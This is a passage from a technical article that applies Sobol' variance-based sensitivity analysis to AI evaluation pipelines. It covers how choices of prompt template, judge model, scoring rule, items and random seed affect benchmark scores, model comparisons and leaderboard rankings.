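With many factors, the evaluator first has to find the important pairs. Owen describes superset importance, which adds up all the variance terms that contain a given pair, including those for larger combinations. Fourteen factors form 91 pairs, so only 91 such numbers are needed. A value of zero means that the two factors do not interact, whatever the other settings. Searching only among factors with high first-order indices can miss interactions. In a pipeline such as Y = 70 + 3tj, for example, t and j interact, but their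 first-order indices are both zero. Some of the surrogate models that replace real runs miss such interactions too.

Another option is to fix one of the interacting factors. With judge +1, changing the template always moves the score by 8 points and accounts for 80% of the remaining variance. With judge −1, it moves the score by 4 points in the opposite direction and accounts for 50%. Either result is clear as long as the report names the judge. The same applies to the interaction between judge and prompting strategy that researchers have measured in real evaluations.

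Human graders can help decide which factor to fix. If they prefer the answers from template +1, judge −1 is probably wrong to score those answers 4 points lower, and the evaluator has a good reason to drop that judge. If they give equal marks to the answers from both templates, judge +1 is more doubtful, because it scores the templates 8 points apart. Human marks provide evidence about the mechanism that no rule for dividing the variance can provide.

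If there is no good reason to fix either factor, the evaluator can report the range. The grid's scores run from 62 to 80, and both extremes occur with template +1. Rohrer and colleagues warn that readers tend to treat the most frequent results as the most likely to be correct. Seven of the eight configurations score 66 or more, but that proportion depends on which options are on the list, so it is not the probability that the model deserves at least 66.

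## Choices that cannot be freely combined

The variance decomposition requires independent factors, which a full grid with equal weights provides by design. But when each evaluator picks one configuration, some options tend to arrive together:

- A scoring rule that looks for a last line such as "Answer: C" goes with a template that asks for that line.
- A judge may come with its own rubric, the written instructions for grading, and evaluators may never use either one alone.
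- A company may build a harness for its own model and never run another model in it.

Some of the missing combinations would run if anyone tried them. In the first invented example, template B works with the strict rule and scores 60%. Other combinations may be impossible, for instance if a harness relies on a function the model lacks. An evaluator can fill in a missing score only if the combination runs.

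### What dependence does to the indices

Suppose the options in the eight-score grid come in recommended pairs, template +1 with judge +1 and template −1 with judge −1. Each option is still used half the time, but 90% of evaluators use a recommended pair and 10% combine options from different pairs. The scoring rule is still chosen independently. The eight scores stay the same, and the total variance rises only from 30 to 30.6.

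| | Independent: S_i, S_Ti | 90% in pairs: S_i, S_Ti |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.03, 0.33 | 0.58, 0.12 |
| Judge | 0.53, 0.83 | 0.75, 0.29 |
| Scoring rule | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Sum | 0.70, 1.30 | 1.46, 0.54 |

The template's first-order index rises because the template is now correlated with the judge. Scores average 76.6 with template +1 and 68.2 with template −1, and most of this gap comes from the judges used with each template. The total-effect index falls because fixing the judge nearly fixes the template too, which leaves little variance for the template to explain.

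When inputs are dependent, the first-order index includes the contribution from dependence and the total-effect index leaves it out, as Kucherenko, Klymenko and Shah (2016) explain in *Sobol' indices for problems defined in non-rectangular domains*. The sums of the first-order and total-effect indices then no longer have their usual meaning. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* notes that first-order effects can add up to more than the whole variance and total effects to less, and both happen in the table.

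Kucherenko and colleagues handle constraints that rule out some combinations by drawing from the full set, discarding the forbidden combinations and rescaling the remaining probabilities. Forbidding even one combination makes the choices dependent. For example, if template +1 never runs with judge −1 and the other three pairs are equally likely, template +1 always runs with judge +1. With scores averaged over the two scoring rules, the template's indices are 0.96 and 0.57, and the judge's are 0.43 and 0.04.

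When factors are dependent, a total-effect index of zero no longer means that a factor has no effect on the score. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) warns that total-effect indices can tend to zero as the correlation between inputs approaches one. If every evaluator kept to the recommended pairs, the template and the judge would both have a total-effect index of exactly zero, although the two pairs score 10 points apart. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, explain that a zero means only that the output can be written as a function of the other inputs. An evaluator can therefore leave either the template or the judge out of the record, but not both.

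The first-order index remains more useful. According to *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008), it still identifies the factor that would reduce the variance most if fixed, provided the other factors change with it as their correlation implies. If evaluators who adopt a common template also adopt its recommended judge as often as before, the variance falls from 30.6 to 13.0 on average, which matches the index of 0.58. If they adopt the template but keep their old judges, it falls only to 29. Iooss and Prieur state the same assumption explicitly. For them, fixing an input means redrawing the remaining inputs from their distribution given the fixed value. A standards body that prescribes a template cannot count on evaluators to choose their judges this way.

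### An index larger than its own total

These problems can be hard to diagnose, as an example from AI cost management shows. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) scores 39 organisations from 0 to 100 on how efficiently they spend money on language models. The score combines three metrics: how much of the input comes from a cache, how often the organisation reuses what it stores there (the cache amortization ratio), and how much of its usage goes to expensive models.

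Wong and colleagues calculated Sobol' indices for the score and found a first-order index of 0.69 and a total-effect index of 0.48 for the cache amortization ratio. The total-effect index includes the first-order effect, so it cannot be the smaller of the two when inputs are independent. They attribute the discrepancy to the correlation of −0.30 between this ratio and the cache hit rate, and advise readers to treat the indices as approximate.

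The explanation is doubtful because Wong and colleagues also say that their estimator samples each metric separately from its own distribution. The inputs to the calculation were therefore independent, however correlated the metrics are across real organisations, and the exact indices for independent inputs cannot come out in this order.

The correlation also looks too weak to explain why the reported first-order index exceeds the total index by 0.21. Iooss and Prieur give formulas for both indices when the score is a weighted sum of two normally distributed inputs. Under these formulas, if the score rises with both inputs and their correlation is −0.30, the first-order index can exceed the total by at most 0.09. The real score is more complicated than a weighted sum, so this limit doesn't rule out the correlation as the explanation.

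Estimation error is a simpler explanation. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) tested a standard pair of estimators on a function with independent inputs, and in some repetitions an input's first-order estimate exceeded its total-effect estimate. This can happen because the two indices are calculated with different formulas, each with its own sampling error. The other two metrics in the token index have total-effect indices of 0.41 and 0.26. If all three totals were accurate and the inputs independent, the first-order index, estimated at 0.69, would have to lie between 0.33 and 0.48. Repeating the calculation with more samples would show whether the estimate moves into that range.

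Even a perfect estimate would describe imaginary organisations whose three metrics vary independently. Some of their combinations of values may not resemble those of any real organisation.

### A decomposition for dependent categories

When factors are independent, the terms of the decomposition are all uncorrelated with one another. For dependent factors, statisticians have long had a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality, which requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own factors. The template-judge interaction must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of the template alone or the judge alone, but the template term and the judge term may be correlated.

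Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, found an explicit way to build such terms for unordered options. They number the N_i options of factor i from 0 and use the last one as a reference. For a set A of factors and a choice z of non-reference options, the building block is

φ_A(x) = Π (1{x_i = z_i} − 1{x_i = N_i − 1}) / p_A(x_A)

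The product runs over the factors in A, 1{...} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and p_A(x_A) is the probability of the combination of options x_A. Each term of the decomposition is a weighted sum of these blocks, and solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients.

With two options per factor, labelled +1 and −1, the block for the template-judge interaction is simply tj divided by the probability of the pair. In the example with 90% recommended pairs, each recommended pair has a probability of 0.45 and each mixed pair 0.05, so the block equals 2.2 for the former and −20 for the latter. Solving the equations gives an overall mean of 72.4 and these terms:

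- ±1 for the template
- ±4 for the judge
- ±2 for the scoring rule
- +0.6 for a recommended pair and −5.4 for a mixed one

For example, the terms for template +1 with judge −1 add up to 72.4 + 1 − 4 − 5.4 = 64, which is the average of that cell over both scoring rules.

The template and the judge have the same terms here as on the balanced grid. The decomposition removes the judge's influence from the template's average, whereas the ordinary first-order index of 0.58 includes it.

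The variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. They are 1, 16, 4 and 3.2, which sum to 24.2, while the total is 30.6. The other 6.4 comes from the covariance between the template's term and the judge's term, so it cannot be attributed to either alone. One proposed measure gives each term its covariance with the score, which splits the 6.4 equally and gives the template 14% and the judge 63%. But such shares can be negative, which makes them hard to explain. If 90% of evaluators used the mixed pairs instead, the template's share would be −12%, because its effect would usually offset the judge's.

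Ferrere and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique if every combination has a positive probability. If some combinations never occur, there are more building blocks than scores to fit, so several decompositions fit the scores equally well. In their example, two factors always take the same value, and the analyst can credit the whole effect to either one without changing the predictions.

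The algorithm then goes through the blocks in a fixed order, single factors before interactions, and keeps each block that adds something new. This favours simple descriptions, which work better for some models than for others. Single-feature effects reproduced the predictions of a model that classifies mushrooms by 22 features almost perfectly, but they explained only 0.3% of the variance for a model that classifies poker hands. The order also matters among single factors. If two factors always change together, the algorithm attributes their effect entirely to the one listed first.

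When some combinations are impossible, the formula can produce interaction blocks that violate hierarchical orthogonality. In Ferrere and colleagues' example, where only three of the four combinations are possible, the interaction block averages −1 instead of the required 0. Their algorithm skips that block because the single-factor blocks already fit all three scores. A larger incomplete grid may need some interaction blocks, and the analyst should check that those meet the condition. In *L2-Boosting on Generalized Hoeffding Decomposition for Dependent Variables Application to Sensitivity Analysis*, Champion, Chastaing and colleagues (2013) enforce this condition directly for continuous inputs by correcting each interaction function until it is uncorrelated with the simpler ones.

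### Comparing analyses that differ in one decision

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) presents DECIDE, a framework for multiverse analysis that applies equally to evaluation pipelines. DECIDE starts from the comparisons that the data allow, collecting sets of analyses that agree on every decision except one. It then measures the spread of results within each set and summarises the spreads over all sets.

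If the spread is the variance and the summary is the mean, measuring the spread first and then summarising over a full grid gives the numerator of the total-effect index. Summarising first and then measuring the spread gives the numerator of the first-order index. Dividing each numerator by the total variance gives the Sobol' index. In one of their examples, a full grid of 1,728 analyses of whether hurricanes with feminine names are deadlier, the choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage had a total effect of 1.035 and a main effect of 0.001, so it mattered almost entirely through interactions with other choices.

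With the range and the maximum instead of variance, DECIDE gives the largest change in score that a decision can cause, which is not a Sobol' index. In the eight-score grid, this change is 14 points for the judge, 8 for the template and 4 for the scoring rule.

One of Rewolinski and colleagues' three rules for incomplete grids is to merge two decisions when one fully determines the other, and to report a single importance for the pair. In a British survey of teenagers, the choice of well-being measure determined whether the answers came from the teenagers or their caregivers, so the two decisions were merged. An evaluator could treat a judge and its rubric the same way, but could not then tell whether the judge or the rubric matters.

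If a decision applies only under some options of another, like the threshold that exists only under the graded rule, they calculate its importance where it applies and report how much of the grid that covers. The result is not a share of the whole variance. In the earlier example, the threshold has a variance of 12 under the graded rule and the total variance is 10, so dividing 12 by 10 gives an impossible share of 1.2. Multiplying the 12 by the 50% coverage before dividing gives the correct total-effect index of 0.6.

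Coverage can depend on whether analyses or options are weighted equally. In an American survey from the same paper, the choice of well-being measure varied for only 5 of the 13 measures of technology use (38%), but those five account for 40,950 of the 40,966 analyses. The two weightings would be equivalent on a full grid, but they differ greatly here.

The third rule covers options that exist only in some branches. When an analysis has no exact partner, Rewolinski and colleagues substitute the average of the closest available ones. Suppose template +1 cannot run with judge −1, so the average of 64 is missing. To measure the judge's importance with template +1, we compare the 78 with 68, the average for judge −1 with the other template. The judge's total effect is then 13 units of variance instead of the 25 on the full grid. The substitute is 4 points too high, and because it comes from a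 different template, the comparison mixes the effects of judge and template. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that the variance decomposition holds only approximately under this rule.

### What published scores can support

Suppose two leaderboards test the same model. One uses template +1 with judge +1 and reports 78, and the other uses template −1 with judge −1 and reports 68, both averaged over the two scoring rules. No method can divide the 10-point difference between the template and the judge from these scores alone, because every division that adds up to 10 fits them equally well. The template could account for all 10 points, for none, or for −4 with the judge contributing 14.

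The methods above fail in different ways on these scores. The first-order index attributes the entire difference to each factor, and the total-effect index attributes none of it to either. Ferrere and colleagues' algorithm attributes it to whichever factor is listed first, Shapley effects split it equally, and DECIDE merges the factors. Merging misleads least, because it reports only that the two packages differ by 10 points.

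With judge +1, the template's effect is 78 minus an unmeasured score. Knowing that this score lies between 0 and 100 only narrows the effect to between −22 and 78.

Testing more models does not separate the template's effect from the judge's either. If both leaderboards tested 50 models, we would know the average gap between the packages more precisely, but the template and the judge would still change together. The extra models would let us check which pairs of models keep the same order under both packages.

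The choice of harness can also be tied to the choice of model. When two companies each report scores for their own model in their own harness, the difference in scores reflects both the models and the harnesses. That comparison may be enough for a customer who will use the model in the same harness, but a developer who plans to use a different one cannot tell how much of the difference will remain.

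Published scores can support a claim about a single factor when two configurations differ only in that factor. Such pairs are worth looking for, although published records may omit other differences, such as a change in software version. The claim holds only for the settings the pair shares.

Running one additional configuration can therefore mislead. If an evaluator runs template +1 with judge −1 and gets 64, template +1 appears to lower the score by 4 points and judge +1 appears to raise it by 14. If the evaluator instead runs template −1 with judge +1 and gets 70, template +1 appears to raise the score by 8 points and judge +1 by only 2. Both sets of comparisons are correct, but extending either one to the whole grid assumes that template and judge do not interact, which cannot be tested with three cells.

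Once the evaluator fills in both missing cells, they can calculate all the indices for any weights. If the leaderboards have published the model's answers, the evaluator can fill in the cells without running the model again, by giving each judge the answers from the other leaderboard.

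## Which score's variance is being divided

Even with a complete grid, there are several outputs to analyse: the score on one item, the average over a benchmark, the difference between two models, or a model's rank. The same judge can account for almost none of the variance in one of these outputs and most of it in another.

### From one item to a benchmark average

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and vary for two reasons. Items differ in difficulty, with a variance of 0.2. Judges differ in leniency, each raising or lowering all scores by its own constant amount. These amounts have a variance of 0.001, a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. For a single score, the judge's index is 0.001/0.201, or 0.5%.

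Now the evaluator averages the scores on 500 randomly chosen items. Easy and hard items largely cancel out, so the item variance is divided by 500, leaving 0.0004. The judge is equally lenient on every item, so its effect doesn't cancel out and still contributes a variance of 0.001. The judge's index for the average score is 0.001/0.0014, or 71%.

| Items averaged | Judge's share of the variance | Standard deviation of the result | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
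|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 45 points | – |
| 100 | 33% | 5.5 points | 89% |
| 500 | 71% | 3.7 points | 71% |
| 5,000 | 96% | 3.2 points | 30% |

The ordinary interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. Coverage is how often such an interval contains the average over all items and all judges, if the errors follow a normal distribution. Coverage falls as the benchmark grows because more items narrow the interval around one judge's average score.

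Both 0.5% and 71% are Sobol' indices. For the average score, the factors are the judge and the whole set of items. A reader can convert one figure into the other if a paper gives the variance components and the number of items.

Averaging over items also shrinks the interaction between items and judges. A judge that is harsh on some items and generous on others therefore affects the average much less than one that is generous on all of them.

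### The same items or other items like them

The item variance of 0.0004 counts only if another evaluator might have drawn different items. If everyone uses the same 500 items, the set of items doesn't vary, and the judge accounts for 100% of the variance in the average.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) applies NIST's distinction between benchmark accuracy (on the fixed questions) and generalized accuracy (on similar questions in general) to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation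 in difficulty between questions even though the questions are fixed.

Keller and colleagues also divide the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one that asks whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more between questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, equal averages imply equal total variances, so the tasks differ only in how that variance splits. Asking each question several times would reduce more of the noise on the logic task.

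Most readers of a benchmark want to know about an ability, so generalized accuracy is the natural target. But Messing notes that several benchmarks publish intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and advises readers to treat these intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

### Total evaluation error

Messing's framework, called total evaluation error, extends the averaging example to a whole pipeline. It describes the score on item i with prompt wording v, temperature h, judge m and repetition r as a sum:

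Y = μ + α_i + φ_v + τ_h + λ_m + (αφ)_iv + (ατ)_ih + (φτ)_vh + (αλ)_im + (φλ)_vm + ε_ivhm + ρ_ivhm,r

Here μ is the overall mean, and the next four terms are the separate effects of the item, wording, temperature and judge. The terms in brackets are pairwise interactions, ε collects the higher-order interactions, and ρ is the noise between repetitions of an identical call. The temperature and judge effects are fixed, and all the others, including the five interactions, are random. For an agent, a different harness counts as a different wording. In a benchmark without a judge, m stands for the model under test.

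The evaluator first runs a small pilot study that crosses the factors, and estimates the variance of each term. A formula then projects the variance of the average for a new design with N items, V wordings, M judges and R repetitions at a fixed temperature:

Var(average) = σ²_α/N + σ²_φ/V + σ²_λ/M + σ²_αφ/(NV) + σ²_ατ/N + σ²_φτ/V + σ²_αλ/(NM) + σ²_φλ/(VM) + σ²_ε/(NVM) + σ²_ρ/(NVMR)

The formula divides each variance by the number of draws the design averages over. R appears only in the last term, so repeating calls reduces only the repetition noise. In Messing's safety study, that noise was large in single scores but made up less than 0.5% of the variance in the average.

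In the invented example, one judge and 500 items give a standard error of 3.7 points. If three judges grade the same 500 answers, the variance is 0.2/500 + 0.001/3 and the standard error is 2.7 points. If one judge grades 1,500 items, the standard error is 3.4 points. Both designs need 1,500 gradings, but using three judges is more precise and needs only a third as many answers from the model.

Dividing any term of the formula by the total gives a Sobol' index for the average. The factors are then the set of items, the set of wordings and the set of judges, each drawn at random. For example, σ²_αλ/(NM) is the variance due to the interaction between the set of items and the set of judges.

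### A test on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Messing took 4,676 of these matches and had three judges score each one with five prompt wordings. He then simulated an evaluator who used one judge and one wording to calculate ordinary 95% intervals. The coverage of these intervals was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. Coverage stayed at or above 95% for intervals from the total evaluation error framework.

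The target in this test was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording, so the result shows how well one configuration represents the panel. The panel itself could be wrong, and human votes provide a separate check. Averaging over the panel raised agreement with the voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated answers from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner directly.

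Noise in a rating also helps developers who test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Messing cites earlier research that found 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. If K versions are equally good, the expected gain from choosing the highest score is

E[max(Z_1, ..., Z_K)] × σ

where the Zs are independent standard normal variables and σ is the standard deviation of the pipeline noise. For 27 versions, the first factor is about 2. Messing estimated the gain in Elo points, the rating scale used in chess:

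| Source of the verdicts | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one wording | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges, five wordings | 32 | 7 |

The sample has a median of 163 matches per model, while models on the live site have a median of 3,464 votes at launch. More votes remove most of the gain under human voting, but most of it remains with a single judge and wording, because their quirks do not average out. A gain of 41 points would raise the expected win rate in an even match from 50% to about 56%.

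The choice of judge is the largest source of noise that developers can exploit in automated judging. They lose that choice on a leaderboard that assigns the same judge and wording to every entry. The 41 points are therefore a better guide to what a developer could gain by running its own evaluation than to what it could gain on such a leaderboard.

### Indices for a score that changes between runs

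So far, the eight-score grid has had one fixed score for each configuration. Suppose repeated runs now vary around each score with a variance of 10. An evaluator can either decompose the variance of the mean score over many runs or analyse single runs with the seed as another factor. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) calls this factor the seed variable.

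The mean still has a variance of 30, so the judge's first-order index is 16/30, or 0.53. A single run has a variance of 40, which lowers the index to 0.40. *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* (Zhu and Sudret, 2020) points out that both methods give the factors the same ranking by first-order index, because only the denominators differ.

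Total-effect indices are harder to interpret when the seed is a factor. If a given seed shifts all eight configurations by the same amount, the scoring rule's total-effect index is 4/40, or 0.10. But the same seed may produce unrelated noise in each configuration, in which case changing the rule also redraws the noise. This adds 5 units of variance, because two unrelated values that each have a variance of 10 have an average variance of 5 around their own mean. The rule's index becomes 9/40, or 0.23. Even a two-option factor with no effect on the average score would have an index of 5/40, or 0.13, so an evaluator could no longer use an index of zero to identify factors that have no effect.

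Evaluators seldom have enough control over the seed to measure these indices. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) notes that most model providers either offer no seed control or do not keep results reproducible when their infrastructure changes. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Presence of Intrinsic Stochasticity* (2023) notes that changes in an imagined seed may have no meaning of their own. It is usually better to decompose the mean and report the variance between runs separately.

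The mean hides any factor that affects only consistency. Zhu and Sudret give the example Y = X_1 + X_2 × Z, where Z is the internal randomness and all three variables are independent and standard normal. X_1 explains half of the variance in a single output and all of the variance in the mean. X_2 has a first-order index of zero in both cases, but it alone determines how much the output varies between runs. Temperature could behave like X_2 if it makes a pipeline's answers less predictable but no better or worse on average.

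### How much scores vary between runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The rate averaged 2.9% on 14 of the pairs and 23.6% on the other 15. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the overall rate to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first, so some of the differing verdicts may reflect answer order rather than the seed.

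Changed verdicts partly cancel when they are averaged into a score. On a benchmark of 100 such pairs, an average of 13.6 verdicts per run would differ from the usual verdict for their pair. Some would change from wins to losses and others from losses to wins, so the number of wins would have a standard deviation of only about 3.

The judges also gave each answer its own score from 1 to 10. Yagubyan attributes 44.7% of the variance in these scores to noise within questions. If only the question and the seed vary, this share is the seed's total-effect index. However, his reliability figures for the individual judges imply noise shares of about 42% and 23%. The combined figure is higher than both, so it probably also includes differences between the judges or between the two answers. Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, which left little variation in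 quality. A wider range of answers would lower the noise share even if the judges were no more consistent.

Agents add noise because a small early difference can lead to a different way of solving the task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst run for each combination was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at a temperature of 0. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so a 2-point improvement based on one run of each system could easily be noise.

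These were mid-sized and large open-weight models, with average scores between about 16% and 64%. Stronger agents can vary less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the model Astra solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and never solved six. The other two had mixed results, so the seed accounts for about 6% of the variance in results for one task in one run, and differences between tasks account for the rest.

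*AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding evaluation five times with a model chosen to be less reliable. Half of the 32 test cases had mixed results, yet the overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. The benchmark attributes 60.5% of that variance to formal verification, the component that records whether the finished work passes its checks. This percentage is a share of variance among parts of the output instead of among inputs, so it is not a Sobol' index and does not identify which factor causes the noise.

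### The difference between two models

Many benchmark results are comparisons. If models A and B answer the same items, the variance of their difference on an item is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Difficult items tend to lower both models' scores, which makes the covariance positive and the difference between the scores less variable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that only the items contribute to this covariance, because the two models' random variation on a given item is independent. Comparing the models item by item therefore removes much of the item variance but none of the variance between runs.

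HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with an accuracy of about 50%, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be statistically significant:

| | One answer per problem | Average of many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing only the overall scores | 12 points | 8 points |
| Comparing problem by problem | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Wang measured these sources of noise for all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that variation between runs usually adds more noise to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of items does. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from repeated runs was about twice the one from the items. Sobol' indices use variances, which are squared standard errors, so the ratio becomes about four to one and the items have a first-order index of about 0.2. For two training runs from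 the same starting point, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of standard errors was about six to one, which gives the items an index of about 0.03.

Lowering the temperature can change these shares without making the comparison more precise. On the coding benchmark CRUXEval, most of the noise came from variation between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and between items at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same. A lower temperature makes reruns agree more closely, which could give an evaluator false confidence that the difference would hold on other items.

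### Ranks and the choices that cancel

A choice that moves all models by the same amount affects their scores but not their order. Suppose that two equally likely judges give three models these scores:

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 |
| Model B | 77 | 67 |
| Model C | 74 | 71 |

The choice of judge contributes a variance of 25 to each of A's and B's scores but none to the difference between them, which is 3 points with either judge. Changing the judge takes A's lead over C from 6 points to −1, a variance of 12.25. C moves from last place to first, even though its score changes the least.

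Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a model term, a judge term and a model-judge interaction. Subtracting one model's score from another's removes the judge term, so the judge can change a difference or a rank only through its interaction with the model. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude from a large judge index for scores that the leaderboard is unreliable. The order can also be unstable when the index is small, if the models' scores are close together.

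Messing acknowledges that his decomposition omits the interaction between judge and model. In his safety study, an item is a question paired with one model's answer, so a judge's preference for a particular model becomes part of the item-judge interaction. The formula divides that interaction by the number of items, but a consistent preference for one model does not average out over more questions, so the projected variance could be too small for comparing models.

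Researchers who rank countries dealt with a similar problem much earlier. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, studied composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score per country. One of their outputs was the average shift in rank:

R = (1/n) Σ |reference rank of country c − new rank of country c|

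The sum runs over all n countries, and the reference ranks come from one chosen version of the indicator. Saisana and colleagues divided the variance of R among discrete choices made in building the indicator, such as how to weight its components. An AI evaluator can do the same with models in place of countries. If the lenient judge's ranks in the table are the reference, switching to the strict judge moves A and B by one place each and C by two, so R is 4/3. A choice that adds 10 points to every model's score gives an R of 0. R summarises rank changes across a leaderboard, but its value depends on the reference version, and it does not show which models moved.

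Ranks can also create interactions that the scores do not have. Suppose A leads B by 1 + t + j points, where the template t and the judge j are each +1 or −1. The lead is additive, and each factor accounts for half of its variance. But A ranks first in three of the four configurations and second only when both factors are −1. The template, the judge and their interaction each account for a third of the variance in A's rank.

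A change of scale can have the opposite effect and matter only for scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested judges that pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. Recalibrating their scores without changing the order improved the scores' overall correlation with the reference values by about 23%, but had almost no effect on the quality of the picks. A change of scale is more likely to alter the ranking of models, because the scores are averaged after the change. A model that scores 5 and 5 on two items has a higher average than one that scores 1 and 8, but squaring every score puts the second model ahead.

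Whether noise between runs changes a ranking depends on the gaps between the models. *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found an average standard deviation of 1.67 points over ten runs of the same model on HumanEval, compared with 0.91 among the ten highest scores on the leaderboard. The inference settings varied slightly between runs, so the 1.67 is not pure seed noise. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, repeated runs varied less than the leading models' scores, with standard deviations of 1.68 and 3.08 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, repeated the agent's runs and the judge's verdicts separately, three times each for two models. The standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.2 points, and the models kept the same order every time.

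## Computing the indices within an evaluation budget

All the indices so far came from complete tables of scores. An evaluator who wants to vary a numerical factor, or too many factors to run every combination within the budget, has to estimate the indices from a sample of configurations. The standard method works for any pipeline but often needs thousands of runs. Factors in AI evaluations usually have only a few options each, which makes it possible to use methods that need fewer runs.

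### Two samples and a swapped column

Estimating a total-effect index requires pairs of configurations that differ in one factor only. Estimating a first-order index requires pairs that share one factor and differ in the rest. The standard design provides both. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, which introduces a software package of that name, describe how to build it:

1. Draw N random configurations and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per factor.
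2. Draw another N configurations independently and write them as a matrix B.
3. For each factor i, copy A but replace column i with column i of B. This gives k hybrid matrices, written A_B^(i).
4. Run the pipeline on every row of A, B and the hybrids, which takes N(k + 2) runs.

The Jansen estimators then compare the scores row by row:

S_Ti ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v]² / V(Y)

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ [f(B)_v − f(A_B^(i))_v]² / V(Y)

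The sums run over the N rows, and V(Y) is the variance of the scores from A and B. The formulas work because half the squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals the distribution's variance on average. The formulas get their name from a 1999 paper, but Lo Piano and colleagues note that Šaltenis and Dzemyda published the total-effect formula in Russian in 1982.

In the eight-score grid, suppose that a row of A has all three factors at +1 and scores 80, and the same row of B has template −1, judge −1 and rule +1 and scores 70. The hybrid row for the template takes its template from B and the other two factors from A, so it scores 72. This row contributes (80 − 72)²/2 = 32 to the average for the total effect and (70 − 72)²/2 = 2 to the average for the first-order effect. Over many rows, these averages approach 10 and 29. Dividing them by the total variance of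 30 gives 0.33 and 0.97, so the total-effect index is 0.33 and the first-order index is 1 − 0.97 = 0.03, as before.

Analysts should check how a paper builds its hybrids before copying its formulas. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) gives the same pair of estimators with A and B exchanged, which is correct if each hybrid is B with one column from A. Its total-effect formula would give 0.97 for the template instead of 0.33 if applied to the hybrids above.

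An evaluator who needs only the total-effect indices can skip the runs for B, which reduces the total to N(k + 1) runs. Practitioners also commonly replace the random numbers with a quasi-random sequence, which spreads the configurations more evenly.

Even large samples can leave considerable error in the estimated indices. Puy and colleagues demonstrate their package on a standard test function with eight inputs, using N = 1,024, which takes 10,240 runs. The 95% interval for the largest first-order index still extends from 0.58 to 0.85.

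### Which estimator to use

The many formulas for the total-effect index differ greatly in accuracy. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs and budgets of 10 to 1,000 runs. They also varied the input distributions and the sampling method, because the results of earlier comparisons had depended heavily on such details.

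The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings of the inputs was about 0.9 for four estimators, including Jansen's, about 0.35 for three others, and about 0.2 for the last. The weaker formulas sometimes reversed the ranking, and some gave indices below 0 or above 1. Jansen's total-effect estimate cannot be negative, because it is a sum of squares. It was also among the best at estimating the index values themselves, whereas Razavi and Gupta's estimator, another of the four that ranked the inputs well, sometimes had large errors.

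The Jansen estimator ranked inputs well with as few as 2 to 20 runs per input, and almost perfectly from 40 to 60. Evaluators may not get the same accuracy, because the test functions had numerical inputs and were designed so that a few inputs caused most of the variance, which makes ranking easier. The "true" indices also came from the Jansen estimator with a larger sample, which could favour it slightly.

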